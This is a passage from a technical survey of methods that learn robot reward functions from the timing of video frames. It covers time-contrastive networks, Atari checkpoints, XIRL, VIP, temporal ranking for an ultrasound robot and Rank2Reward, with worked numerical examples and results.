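Using the score to weight recorded actions also avoids hovering and loops, because the robot only imitates those actions and never searches for a higher score. Suppose a recording has four stretches in which the score changes by +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.2. One possible rule gives each stretch a weight of $e^{\Delta/0.1}$, where Δ is the change. The weights are then 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 0.14, and the stretch with the largest rise receives 84 percent of the total. The weights should depend on the change because weighting by the score itself would favor the end of every attempt, however clumsy, and neglect the beginning.

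The robot cannot exploit errors in the score, but they still affect what it learns. In the jammed peg example, the stretch in which the robot pulls back gets almost no weight, so the policy may never learn to free the peg.

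## Learning embeddings from time

The rewards in the previous section assume that a program can already measure how far a task has advanced. The first robotics methods to learn this from the timing of frames used an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Training places the embeddings of images from related moments close together, and the reward for a new image depends on how far its embedding is from that of a chosen image in a demonstration. Four methods of this kind appeared between 2017 and 2022.

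### Two cameras on one moment

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed people handling cups and bottles with two smartphones at once. Training uses three images at a time. The *anchor* is a frame from one phone, the *positive* is the frame the other phone recorded at the same moment, and the *negative* comes from a different moment in the same recording. The embedding $f$ should satisfy

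$$\lVert f(x^a)-f(x^p)\rVert^2 + \alpha < \lVert f(x^a)-f(x^n)\rVert^2$$

where α is a margin, set to 0.2. The *triplet loss* is the amount by which an example misses this condition. If the squared distance to the positive is 0.1, a negative at 0.25 adds a penalty of 0.05 and a negative at 0.5 adds none.

The anchor and the negative look similar because they show the same hand and cup a moment apart, while the anchor and the positive can look very different. To meet the condition, the network has to ignore the camera angle and detect what changed between the two moments, such as the tilt of the bottle.

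The researchers also tried a version for video from one camera, in which the positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor and the negative is a frame more than 0.4 seconds away.

The reward comes from a single video of a person doing the task. At step $t$, a program compares the embedding $w_t$ of the robot's camera image with the embedding $v_t$ of frame $t$ of the video:

$$R_t = -a\lVert w_t-v_t\rVert^2 - b\sqrt{\epsilon+\lVert w_t-v_t\rVert^2}$$

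Here $a$ and $b$ are weights and ε is a small constant. The first term dominates when the robot is far from the demonstration, and the second makes its movements more precise when it is close.

In the main experiment, a robot arm learned to pour beads from one cup into another. The network trained on about an hour of video: 20 minutes of people pouring, 20 minutes of people moving, tipping and spilling cups, and 20 minutes of robot arms handling cups. The training data therefore included failures, unlike the data for a ranking learned only from good attempts. The robot then practiced in rounds of ten attempts, guided by one video of a person pouring liquid. After ten rounds it consistently poured most of the 189 grams of beads. With a different human video it needed twenty rounds.

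Both the one-camera version, which trained on the same footage, and features from a network trained to classify photographs failed at pouring. For every method, Sermanet and colleagues started the robot with extra random movement in its wrist, the joint that matters most for pouring. This made the task easier but does not explain why only the two-camera version succeeded.

A separate test on pouring videos gives some idea of what the embedding contains. The researchers matched each frame to the closest frame in another video and checked whether the two agreed on several facts about the scene. The matched frames disagreed 7.8 percent of the time on whether a hand was touching the container, compared with 49.9 percent for frames chosen at random. They disagreed 31.5 percent of the time on whether the receiving cup held any liquid, compared with 48.4 percent for random frames. The question about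 liquid had the highest error of the four yes-or-no questions, and it is the one most closely related to whether the task is done.

### Whether the embedding contains progress

In Rank2Reward, the frame-ranking method, Yang and colleagues argue that the time-contrastive embedding does not capture progress toward a goal, because the distance between two images does not show whether the robot is moving toward the goal or away from it. They add that following a demonstration requires the robot and the demonstrator to be aligned in time.

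The first criticism is right about the embedding. If we play every training video backward, simultaneous frames are still simultaneous and negatives still come from other moments, so the loss does not change. An embedding trained on videos of drawers being opened would fit videos of drawers being closed equally well. The loss also does not require a frame three seconds away to be farther away in the embedding than a frame one second away, once both are past the margin.

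The tracking reward, however, restores the direction, because the frames of the demonstration come in order. Suppose that neighboring frames in the five-frame drawer video lie 1 apart along a straight line in the embedding, and that the reward consists of only its first term, with a weight of 1.

| What the robot does | Frame it matches at each of five steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps pace with the video | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
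| Stops with the drawer half open | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | −1 |
| Starts one step late | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | −4 |
| Moves twice as fast, then waits | 1, 3, 5, 5, 5 | −6 |
| Never moves | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −30 |

The robot that never moves gets the lowest total and the robot that completes the task on schedule gets the highest, so this reward does reflect progress, through the numbering of the demonstration's frames. But the numbering also penalizes the fast robot, which has the drawer fully open two steps early and still scores below two robots that never open it fully. The criticism about alignment in time therefore still applies. If the operator is slow, like the one whose joystick moves the arm in one plane at a time, the robot would get the highest reward by being just as slow.

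### Checkpoints in a game video

Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, kept the order of a demonstration but not its pace. They used three Atari games in which an agent almost never scores by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the first points are about 100 steps from the start. For each game, they trained the embedding network on three YouTube videos of people playing. The videos differed from the agent's view of the game in resolution and color, and some had text or other additions on screen.

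The training task is *temporal distance classification*. The network receives two frames from one video and chooses which of six ranges contains the gap between them: 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 or 21–200 frames. Unlike the triplet loss, this task doesn't require tuning a margin and a time window for positives. In a second task, the network estimates the gap between a frame and a snippet of the game's sound, because sounds often mark events such as picking up an object.

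This embedding roughly captures how much time separates two frames, but not which came first. This is because the classifier begins by multiplying the two embeddings element by element, and the product is the same in either order.

To measure how well the embedding matched different videos, Aytar and colleagues took a frame from one video, found the closest frame in a second video, and then found the closest frame to that one in the first. They counted a success if the search ended within one frame of where it started. By this strict standard, the combined training succeeded for only 44.2 percent of frames, against 42.0 percent without sound, 32.2 percent for the one-camera time-contrastive method and 30.5 percent for a comparison of raw pixels.

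The reward tolerates such errors. The researchers placed a *checkpoint* at every sixteenth frame of a single video, which gives about 560 checkpoints for ten minutes of play. The agent receives a reward of 0.5 when the similarity between its own image and either of the next two checkpoints in the sequence passes a threshold. Each checkpoint gives this reward at most once, so staying near one adds nothing. The agent can take any number of steps to reach the next checkpoint.

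| Game | Best earlier method in the comparison | Average human | Checkpoint reward only | Checkpoint reward plus game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,660 | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
| Pitfall! | 57 | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
| Private Eye | 42,457 | 69,571 | 98,213 | 98,763 |

Each checkpoint result is the average over 200 games played by the best policy. The same learning algorithm without a demonstration scored nothing in the first two games. When checkpoints were compared by raw pixels, the agent reached about 17,000 points in Private Eye and made no progress in the other games, so both the embedding and the checkpoints mattered.

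These were striking results in 2018. But an Atari game is nearly the same every time, so a route copied from one video stays valid, whereas a drawer that a robot has to open may be in a different place at each attempt.

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player walks to a key and then returns to the start. The one-camera time-contrastive embedding laid out this walk as a single curve, with the two halves apart. Aytar and colleagues consider this a defect, since the player passes through the same places twice. But some separation is useful for a progress score, because a player who is walking back has the key and is further along. The separation is a defect if the network bases it on elapsed time, regardless of whether the player has the key.

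### Aligning different bodies and speeds

Both of these rewards follow one particular demonstration. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) wanted a reward that works for a learner whose body differs from the demonstrator's. For example, a hand may put five pens into a cup by scooping up all five at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one by one. Matching frame 40 of one attempt with frame 40 of the other then makes no sense. Zakka and colleagues object to time-contrastive networks for this reason, and because some tasks have steps that can be done in more than one order.

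They trained the embedding with *temporal cycle consistency*, a method from 2019 that looks for matching moments in two videos without any labels. Take frame $t$ of video A, with embedding $a_t$. The program blends the embeddings $b_k$ of all the frames of video B, giving more weight to those closer to $a_t$:

$$\tilde b = \sum_k \frac{e^{-\lVert a_t-b_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\lVert a_t-b_m\rVert^2}}\; b_k$$

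It then returns to A, weights A's frames by their closeness to $\tilde b$, and computes their average position, μ. The penalty is $(\mu-t)^2$. If the search starts at frame 2 and $\tilde b$ lies midway between frames 2 and 3 of A, then μ is 2.5 and the penalty is 0.25. Training reduces this penalty over many frames and pairs of videos, so that each moment in one video gets a distinct counterpart in the others.

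The resulting embedding shows which moments correspond, whatever the speed of each video. It depends on the videos having some moments in common, such as when all five pens are in the cup. Like the two earlier embeddings, it has no built-in direction, since the penalties stay the same if every video runs backward.

Zakka and colleagues add the direction afterward. They define the goal $g$ as the average embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations. The reward for an image is minus the squared distance between its embedding and $g$, rescaled. This reward depends only on the state and is never positive, so a robot that waits anywhere short of the goal gets a negative reward at every step. The robot can choose its own pace because the reward doesn't depend on matching any particular demonstration. However, cycle consistency does not require the distance to $g$ to shrink from each frame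 to the next, so whether it does has to be checked by experiment.

The experiments used a flat, simulated sweeping task in which an agent pushes three objects into a target zone. The agent had one of four bodies: a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper with two arms. Each body performed 1,000 demonstrations. The gripper's demonstrations were on average 2.3 times as long as those of the long stick, which could sweep up all three objects at once. In each of four tests, the embedding was trained on three of the bodies, and the fourth then learned the task from the reward alone. The held-out agents learned considerably better with this reward than with rewards from a one-camera time-contrastive network, a classifier of goal images or an earlier method for transferring skills between bodies. The paper presents these results as learning curves averaged over five training runs.

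A further test used real videos of people pushing an object to train the reward for a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster than with the task's own success signal or with an earlier method that required people to match human and robot frames by hand. The comparison with the earlier method is loose because its figures came from its original paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm. Zakka and colleagues did not train a policy on a physical robot. In another example, an arm collides with a drawer and fails to open it, but the learned reward still gives it some credit for approaching. They count this as an advantage over a reward that stays at zero. The partial credit helps early in training, but it also means that the score can rise without the drawer opening.

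### Distance to a goal as a value

*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) builds the direction of time into training. Its method, VIP, learns a *goal-conditioned* value function, which takes the current image and a goal image and estimates the return from trying to reach the goal. The reward is the step cost used earlier to link time and value, so the value is minus the discounted number of steps left.

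Learning such a value normally requires a record of the actions taken, which videos of people lack. Ma and colleagues start with the problem of finding a policy over human actions that earns the highest return while staying close to the behavior in the videos. They then switch to the problem's *dual*, a related optimization problem in which the unknown is the value function. If transitions are deterministic, the dual doesn't involve actions, so the value function can be learned from pairs of consecutive frames.

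The last step is to define the value as minus the distance between the embeddings of the two images. Let $d(o)$ be the distance from image $o$ to the last frame of a clip. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(o_{\text{first}})\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\,1+\gamma d(o_{\text{next}})-d(o)}\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over clips and frames. The first term pulls the first frame of a clip toward the last. The second term grows when a frame is too close to the end compared with the frame after it, so it pushes earlier frames away. If every frame's distance equals 1 plus γ times the next frame's distance, a frame $n$ steps from the end has a distance of $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. With γ at 0.9, the five drawer frames lie 3.44, 2.71, 1.90, 1.00 and 0 from the goal.

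The paper prints this loss with the signs of the two distances in the exponent swapped. Liu and colleagues noticed that the printed version disagrees with the paper's code. The version shown here matches the code and follows from substituting the distance into the paper's earlier equations.

Any segment of a video has a first and a last frame, so training uses randomly cut clips and treats the last frame of each as a goal. The embedding thus learns roughly how long people take to get from one scene to another. A user still has to supply an image of the goal. Distance in the embedding is also the same in both directions, although the number of steps often is not. Breaking an egg takes one step and cannot be undone, but the embedding must make the distance from the whole egg to the broken one the same as the distance back.

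In a small test, Ma and colleagues trained VIP and a time-contrastive network on demonstrations of one task and measured each frame's distance to the last frame. VIP's distance fell smoothly, but the time-contrastive distance had many local minima where a robot following it could get stuck. This supports the view that the time-contrastive embedding needs a demonstration to track and works poorly as a plain distance to a goal.

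VIP's reward for a step is the decrease in distance to the goal image, which makes it a difference reward without the discount. Ma and colleagues split it, as in the previous section, into a shaping term and a small reward for a high score, and conclude that it preserves the optimal policy. That policy is the best one for getting close to the goal image in the embedding, which may not be the best one for the task.

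The training videos came from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person recordings of everyday activities, and contained no robots. The researchers then froze the network and used it on new tasks. In a simulated kitchen with twelve tasks, three camera positions and two levels of difficulty, a planner tried out sequences of movements and kept those with the best reward. VIP's success rate was about 30 percent, and it rose to 44 percent when the planner tried more sequences. Other embeddings often got worse with more sequences, because a stronger search found more ways to score well without doing the task. Reinforcement learning succeeded 40 percent of the time with VIP's reward and never with only a success signal.

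On a real robot arm, Ma and colleagues used the reward to weight the movements in about 20 recorded demonstrations per task. They compared VIP with R3M, an earlier embedding trained on the same human videos with a time-contrastive loss and written descriptions. The figures are success rates over ten attempts.

| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, plain copying | R3M, weighted | R3M, plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
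| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Place a melon | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Ten attempts is a small sample, but the difference on the last two tasks is too large to be luck. The large collection of human video was essential. When the researchers trained VIP on only the 20 or so demonstrations for each task, the robot failed at all four tasks, and a safety check stopped almost every attempt early.

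### A loss with no lower limit

Liu and colleagues object that VIP's loss has no minimum. Suppose the distances have the ideal form, multiplied by a constant $c$, so that a frame $n$ steps from the end lies at $c(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. For a clip with $N$ steps, the first term of the loss is $c(1-\gamma^N)$. In the second term, every exponent equals $1-c$, so the logarithm of the average is also $1-c$. The sum is

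$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - c\,\gamma^N$$

The loss decreases without bound as $c$ increases. For the drawer video, with γ at 0.9 and four steps, the loss is 0.34 when $c$ is 1, −5.6 when $c$ is 10 and −64.6 when $c$ is 100. Training could therefore keep lowering the loss by scaling up the embedding, without learning anything new about drawers.

The algebra is correct, but the scaling does little harm. Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the order of the frames and their relative spacing unchanged, so the score still means the same thing. For long clips, inflating the distances also barely lowers the loss. Over 50 steps, raising $c$ from 1 to 10 reduces it by only 0.05. Liu and colleagues say that when they trained VIP successfully, the learned distances did resemble the ideal ones times a constant and training appeared to settle, but they object that nothing guarantees this. Dinesh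 Jayaraman is an author of both papers, so this is partly self-criticism.

### As baselines for later methods

By 2024, these methods served mainly as points of comparison. Yang and colleagues tested a time-contrastive network with a tracking reward on eight tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It performed about as well as some other baselines but never matched their own frame-ranking method. But they used the one-camera version, which had already failed at pouring in 2017, so their result is only weak evidence about the two-camera method.

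In 2026, Liu and colleagues compared VIP with TimeRewarder, their method for predicting the time between two frames, on ten Meta-World tasks. TimeRewarder did better on all ten, whether VIP used the same image network or a smaller one. VIP gave no credit for grasping a basketball without lifting it. The midair window-opening misled only VIP and frame ranking. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this to the goal image, which provides little guidance when the robot's view is far from it.

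The comparison leaves out VIP's distinctive feature, its training on a vast range of human activities. Liu and colleagues trained it on 100 demonstrations of each task, and Ma and colleagues found that it failed when it learned from one task's demonstrations alone. The 2026 result is good evidence that VIP's loss is a poor choice for learning a reward from a single task's videos, but it does not test whether a reward learned from general human video can save the effort of collecting task videos. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 paper includes XIRL as a baseline, so they don't show how cycle consistency compares with later methods.

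## Learning the order of frames from pairwise comparisons

Most of the embedding methods use a demonstration to follow or an image of the goal to determine which direction is progress. Frame ranking instead learns the direction during training, by teaching a network to score the later of two frames higher. Burke and colleagues developed a version for a robot that searches with an ultrasound probe, and Yang and colleagues developed one, Rank2Reward, for robot arms that push, open and sweep things. Both use the Bradley–Terry model, and they differ most in how they handle images unlike any in the demonstrations.

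### An expert who has to search

Someone looking for a lump with an ultrasound probe spends much of the time in the wrong place. The image depends on the probe's position and pressure, the thickness of the gel and any air pockets. The operator can judge all this only from the monitor, so a recording may contain long stretches of useless images and a brief glimpse of the target before the operator loses it.

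Such recordings mislead *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, the standard way of inferring a reward from demonstrations when Burke and colleagues began this work. It assumes that a demonstrator chooses a plan ζ with a probability that grows exponentially with the plan's total reward:

$$p(\zeta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s \in \zeta} r(s)\Big)$$

If one plan has a total reward 1 higher than another, the demonstrator is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. The learning program searches for rewards that make the recorded plans probable. Burke and colleagues object that this in effect treats whatever appears often as valuable.

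An invented example shows the problem. A recording has ten images: three of empty gel, one glimpse of the target, three more of empty gel and finally three of the target. Empty gel appears six times and the target four times. If the robot could choose each image freely, the maximum-entropy rewards that best explain the recording would be higher for empty gel than for the target by ln(6/4), or 0.41.

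Ranking the frames gives the opposite answer. Of the 45 pairs, 24 compare the target with empty gel, and the target comes later in 21 of them. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put the target above empty gel by ln(21/3), or about 1.95. In the other three pairs, the glimpse comes before empty gel, which counts against the target, but the model allows for such exceptions.

In the grid tests described earlier, maximum entropy matched ranking when the demonstrators walked straight to the target, with an average reward of 9.58. When the demonstrators had to explore first, its average reward fell to 3.31, compared with 7.42 for ranking.

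*Learning rewards from exploratory demonstrations using probabilistic temporal ranking* (Burke, Lu and colleagues, 2020), a longer version published in a journal in 2023, also tested the two methods that rank whole attempts. With exploring demonstrators, T-REX averaged 0.42 and D-REX 0.49. Both were at a disadvantage. For T-REX, the researchers had to rank the five recordings using length as a rough guide to quality, and the method improved a good deal with more recordings. The noise that D-REX adds helps little if the demonstrator is already wandering. Ranking frames continued to work as the demonstrations grew longer and more exploratory, and failed only when they never reached the goal.

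### A reward with error bars

The ultrasound method first turns each scan into a code of 16 numbers using a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it from the compressed version. A *Gaussian process* then assigns a reward to each code. A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from some of its values by assuming that similar inputs have similar outputs, and it gives an uncertainty with each estimate. To fit the rewards, the program draws pairs of images from the demonstrations and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between their rewards.

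Suppose the only known image has a reward of 2, with no noise, and the *length scale*, which sets how far the influence of an image extends, is 1. With the paper's formula for similarity, the predictions are:

| Distance from the known image | Predicted reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Far from any known image, the prediction returns to 0 and the uncertainty reaches its maximum, which is sensible for an out-of-distribution state. In the grid, ranking gave fairly neutral rewards to squares that no demonstrator had visited. Burke and colleagues note that a designer could also subtract the uncertainty from the reward to keep a robot in familiar territory, or add it to make the robot explore.

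The method depends as much on the assumption that similar images have similar rewards as on the ranking model. If each frame's reward could be set independently, the rewards that best fit the comparisons would rise with the frame number, and the ranking model's tolerance for dips would never be used. The Gaussian process prevents this. For example, empty gel late in a search looks like empty gel at the start, so both must have about the same reward.

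In an experiment that supports this reading, Burke and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network, which can handle more data but gives no uncertainty estimates. Without the autoencoder, the network learned a reward that rose steadily through each recording and agreed with human judgments only about as well as linear time labels did. They suspect that the network had fitted insignificant differences in appearance. Adding the autoencoder improved the results. Pairwise comparisons therefore do not always avoid the fault of linear labels, because a network that can tell every frame apart may learn the same reward from both.

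### The scanning robot

The main experiment used a blob of Blu Tack, about 30 by 20 millimeters, suspended in a soft plastic container full of ultrasound gel. A person guided the robot's arm by hand through ten searches, and the program drew 50,000 pairs of images from the recordings. The maximum-entropy method got only ten data points from the same recordings, because it treats each one as a single plan. Burke and colleagues give this as one reason why ranking did better. However, many of the 50,000 comparisons follow from others, so the difference in the amount of data is smaller than these counts imply.

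The researchers collected 5,000 human comparisons of ultrasound images to find out what people consider a good scan, then used a ranking model to order about 5,000 images. The temporal-ranking reward agreed with this order better than maximum entropy, linear labels, T-REX and a score for similarity to the final image did.

The robot searched a space of 50 by 50 by 30 millimeters without training a policy. After each image, it fitted a second Gaussian process that predicted the reward at every probe position, then moved to the position with the highest sum of expected reward and uncertainty. For example, it would try a poorly known position with an expected reward of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.6, which sum to 1.1, before a familiar one with 0.8 and 0.1, which sum to 0.9. As the uncertainty shrinks, the robot settles on the best position it has found. The robot gains nothing by hovering or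 moving in loops, because the goal is to find one good image, not to accumulate reward.

Burke and colleagues ran 15 trials of about five minutes with each reward, using the same image codes and search procedure. The final images had an average rating of 0.254 (standard deviation 0.079) with temporal ranking and 0.119 (standard deviation 0.198) with maximum entropy. With maximum entropy, the robot missed the target more often, and when it found the target it tended to show it off-center or only in part. The ratings come from the model of human preferences and their scale is arbitrary, so the ratio of the two averages does not measure how much better the images were. The gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though all the trials used the same kind of target and container. The robot's scans were still noisier than a person's because it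 could not spread the gel evenly.

### Tasks with no goal to approach

Burke and colleagues also tested the idea on tasks other than searching. They trained the neural version on 100 demonstrations for each of five standard simulated control tasks and compared it with two forms of adversarial imitation learning, GAIL and AIRL. The AIRL reward is log(D/(1 − D)), where D is again the estimated probability that the behavior is the expert's. The table gives the average return of the best of three training runs, and higher is better.

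| Task | Expert | Temporal ranking | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum: swing up and balance | −150 | −189 | −315 | −948 |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-part arm | −74 | −82 | −293 | −78 |
| Hopper: hop forward on one leg | 3,437 | 183 | 3,416 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah: run forward | 1,194 | 131 | 1,220 | 1,000 |
| Ant: walk on four legs | 801 | −1,559 | 886 | −15 |

Ranking did well on the two swing-up tasks, where the goal is to reach a position, although it did no better than AIRL on Acrobot. It failed completely at hopping, running and walking. In these tasks one stride looks much like the next, and the simulators by default leave the distance traveled out of the learner's observations, so a later state is no better than an earlier one and may not even look different. On Ant, the return was far below zero, which is worse than learning nothing useful.

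Breakout is a partial exception. A ranking reward learned from 20 recordings trained an agent to play reasonably well, although the game has no final position to aim for. Burke and colleagues explain that in such games the reward favors images associated with surviving for a long time. It probably helps that the wall loses bricks during play, so the screen shows how far the game has advanced.

### From pairs of frames to a reward

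Yang and colleagues wanted a reward for reinforcement learning from camera images, with no record of the demonstrator's actions. Rank2Reward starts by drawing two frames, $s_i$ and $s_j$, from the same video. A neural network gives each a score $u$, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}_{i>j}\,\log\frac{e^{u(s_i)}}{e^{u(s_i)}+e^{u(s_j)}}+\mathbb{1}_{i<j}\,\log\frac{e^{u(s_j)}}{e^{u(s_i)}+e^{u(s_j)}}\right]$$

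The symbol $\mathbb{1}_{i>j}$ equals 1 if frame $i$ is later and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two terms counts for each pair. That term is the logarithm of the probability that the later frame wins. (A formula just before this one in the paper has the wrong frame's score in the numerator, but the training objective is correct.) The paper's informal premise of steady progress justifies favoring the later frame, but its formal assumption about positive rewards does not, as an earlier section showed.

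The next step turns scores into rewards. Yang and colleagues set the score of the starting frame to 0. The probability that a state $s$ ranks above the start is then

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(s)}}$$

and the reward is the logarithm of $p(s)$. Adding up these logarithms over an attempt gives the logarithm of the probability that every state in it beats the start, if the comparisons are independent. For the five drawer frames, with scores of 0 to 4:

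| Frame | Score | Probability of progress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: drawer shut, hand at a distance | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 2: hand on the handle | 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| 3: open by a finger's width | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 4: half open | 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 5: fully open | 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

The reward rises by 0.38 when the hand reaches the handle but by only 0.03 when the half-open drawer opens fully. A better fit to the order shrinks this last increase further, to 0.002 with scores of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The signal is weakest at the end of the task, where a robot still has to be precise.

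The loss depends only on differences between scores, so setting the starting score to 0 is also a separate decision. If the network gave the five frames scores of 5 to 9 and nobody subtracted 5, all the rewards would lie between −0.007 and 0, giving the robot almost no guidance.

### Keeping the robot near the demonstrations

A plain neural network has no equivalent of the Gaussian process's return to 0. To keep the policy from exploiting states that the network overrates, Yang and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the robot's states depart from the expert's:

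$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[\log p(s)\big] - \alpha\, D_{KL}(d^\pi, d^e), \qquad D_{KL}(d^\pi, d^e) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^e(s)}\right]$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$, $d^e(s)$ is how often the expert does, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence*, $D_{KL}$, is 0 when the two frequencies match and grows as the policy spends more time in states the expert rarely visits.

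Nobody can compute these frequencies directly for camera images, but the objective needs only their ratio, and a classifier can estimate that. If a classifier sees equal numbers of expert frames and robot frames, the best possible estimate that a frame came from the expert is $D = d^e/(d^e+d^\pi)$. Rearranging gives $D/(1-D) = d^e/d^\pi$. A frame four times as common in the expert's videos as in the robot's attempts should get a D of 0.8, and 0.8/0.2 is 4. Putting this into the objective gives a reward for each state:

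$$r(s) = \log p(s) + \alpha \log\frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)}$$

The table uses invented numbers, with α set to 1, to show how the two parts combine. In the last row, the ranking network is badly wrong about a state it has never seen.

| State | Score | Ranking part | D | Classifier part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer half open, as in the videos | 3 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Drawer shut, where the robot spends too long | 0 | −0.69 | 0.20 | −1.39 | −2.08 |
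| Arm jammed against the cabinet, never in the videos | 6 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −3.89 | −3.89 |

The ranking network trains once on the videos and then stays fixed. The program then alternates between collecting the robot's attempts, training the classifier on expert and robot frames, and improving the policy with the combined reward. The classifier keeps changing because the robot's behavior changes. If the robot learns to visit the same states as the expert in the same proportions, the classifier's output D becomes 0.5 everywhere and only the ranking part of the reward remains.

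If we ignore the physical limits on how a robot can move between states, the best policy visits each state in proportion to $d^e(s)\,p(s)^{1/\alpha}$, the expert's frequency weighted toward later frames. Suppose the expert spends a fifth of the time in each of the five drawer states and the scores run from 0 to 4. With α at 1, the best policy spends 12 percent of its time in the first state and 24 percent in the last. With α at 0.1, it spends almost no time in the first and 47 percent in the last. A strong penalty therefore makes the robot copy the expert, including any delays, while a weak one leaves it freer to exploit mistakes in the ranking. Like other rewards that penalize a robot's own attempts, this one also discourages shortcuts that the demonstrator never took.

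When they introduce the algorithm, Yang and colleagues also write the reward without the logarithm, as the product $p\,(D/(1-D))^\alpha$. Both forms rank states in the same order, but the product is always positive, so the agent again has an incentive to hover.

A maze experiment shows what the classifier adds. The maze has two walls, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, and the network's only input is the agent's position. Yang and colleagues trained the ranking on 20 demonstrations and mapped its score over the whole maze. Some regions no expert had visited scored high, and an agent that always moved toward a higher score would not necessarily reach the goal. The classifier was also crude at first and mostly favored the right half of the maze. As the agent practiced, its attempts gave the classifier examples of other places, and the combined reward came to guide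 the agent from start to goal.

### Eight simulated tasks

Yang and colleagues tested Rank2Reward on eight simulated Meta-World tasks, training each method for 1.5 million steps with three random seeds. They measured the average return over ten test attempts. Return can be high for partial progress as well as for success.

Rank2Reward was clearly better than the other methods at hammering, opening a drawer, pressing a button and assembling parts, and it matched the best of them at reaching and closing a door. On the other two of the eight tasks, opening a door and pushing an object, it did clearly worse than ROT. ROT uses *optimal transport*, which pairs the frames of the robot's attempt with the frames of a demonstration so that the total difference is as small as possible, and it rewards a close match. ROT ignores the order of the frames, so frame order gave no advantage over plain matching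 on these two tasks. This was true even though the comparison left out the part of ROT that copies the expert's actions, because Rank2Reward has no access to them.

The comparison with AIRL is the best measure of what ranking contributes, because AIRL amounts to Rank2Reward without the ranking. Its reward is exactly the classifier part of the combined reward with α set to 1. On reaching, pushing and opening a door, Yang and colleagues describe Rank2Reward as comparable to AIRL or slightly better. Ranking made a large difference only on the other tasks, several of which need a sequence of movements.

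They also tested the ranking without the classifier. They plot this version with the other methods, so their claim of a distinct lead on four tasks includes a lead over it, but they do not discuss it separately or report a number for it. The maze remains their most direct evidence for the classifier.

Rank2Reward has since become a standard baseline for newer rewards. For example, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) report in *Rank-Then-Act* that a reward from a vision-language model gave higher success rates than Rank2Reward in Game Boy games.

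### Six tasks on a real arm

On a real robot arm, Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward only with GAIL. They used different measures for different tasks, and lower is better for all of them.

| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance from the goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | Final distance from the goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Pushing around an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
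| Opening a drawer | Steps needed to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
| Sweeping | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn | Learned | Failed |

Even the harder tasks took less than two hours of practice on the robot. Both methods learned to reach and push, but only Rank2Reward learned the tasks with several stages or a detour. This fits the simulated results, where ranking also helped least with reaching and pushing.

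The table gives one number for each task and no measure of the variation between training runs, so small differences such as 0.31 against 0.43 centimeters mean little. The failures on harder tasks are more convincing because they are consistent. But the comparison left out ROT, which had beaten Rank2Reward at pushing in simulation, so the real-robot results show an advantage over only one weak competitor.

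### Everyday videos and remaining limits

A reward trained on videos of one task is useful only for that task. To see whether ranking could work more broadly, Yang and colleagues used Ego4D, the collection of first-person videos on which Ma and colleagues had trained VIP. They took 27,000 clips of people handling objects, each about eight seconds long, and trained on 20,000 of them. The ranking network received the frame it had to score and the last frame of the clip, which served as the goal. They also trained a classifier to predict whether a frame and a goal image came from the same clip.

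They then scored four randomly chosen clips held out of training, once with the correct goal and once with the goal from another clip. One clip showed someone bringing a water bottle to their mouth and unscrewing the cap. The reward rose through the clip with the correct goal, but with the wrong goal it was lower and did not rise consistently.

This is weak evidence that the reward measures progress. Frames from different clips usually show different rooms, so the classifier can reject a wrong goal by its background. Frames near the end of a clip also tend to look more like its last frame, whatever the person is doing. The researchers did not train a robot with this reward, and the test included no failed attempts.

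Yang and colleagues acknowledge that internet video is hard to use because a human hand does not look or move like a robot gripper. They add that adversarial training can be unstable and that the classifier is sensitive to moving scenes and background changes. This sensitivity matters because the classifier is the part of the reward that is supposed to protect the robot from errors in the ranking. If the light changes between the demonstrations and practice, the classifier can separate expert frames from robot frames by brightness alone, and it will then penalize the robot for correct states.

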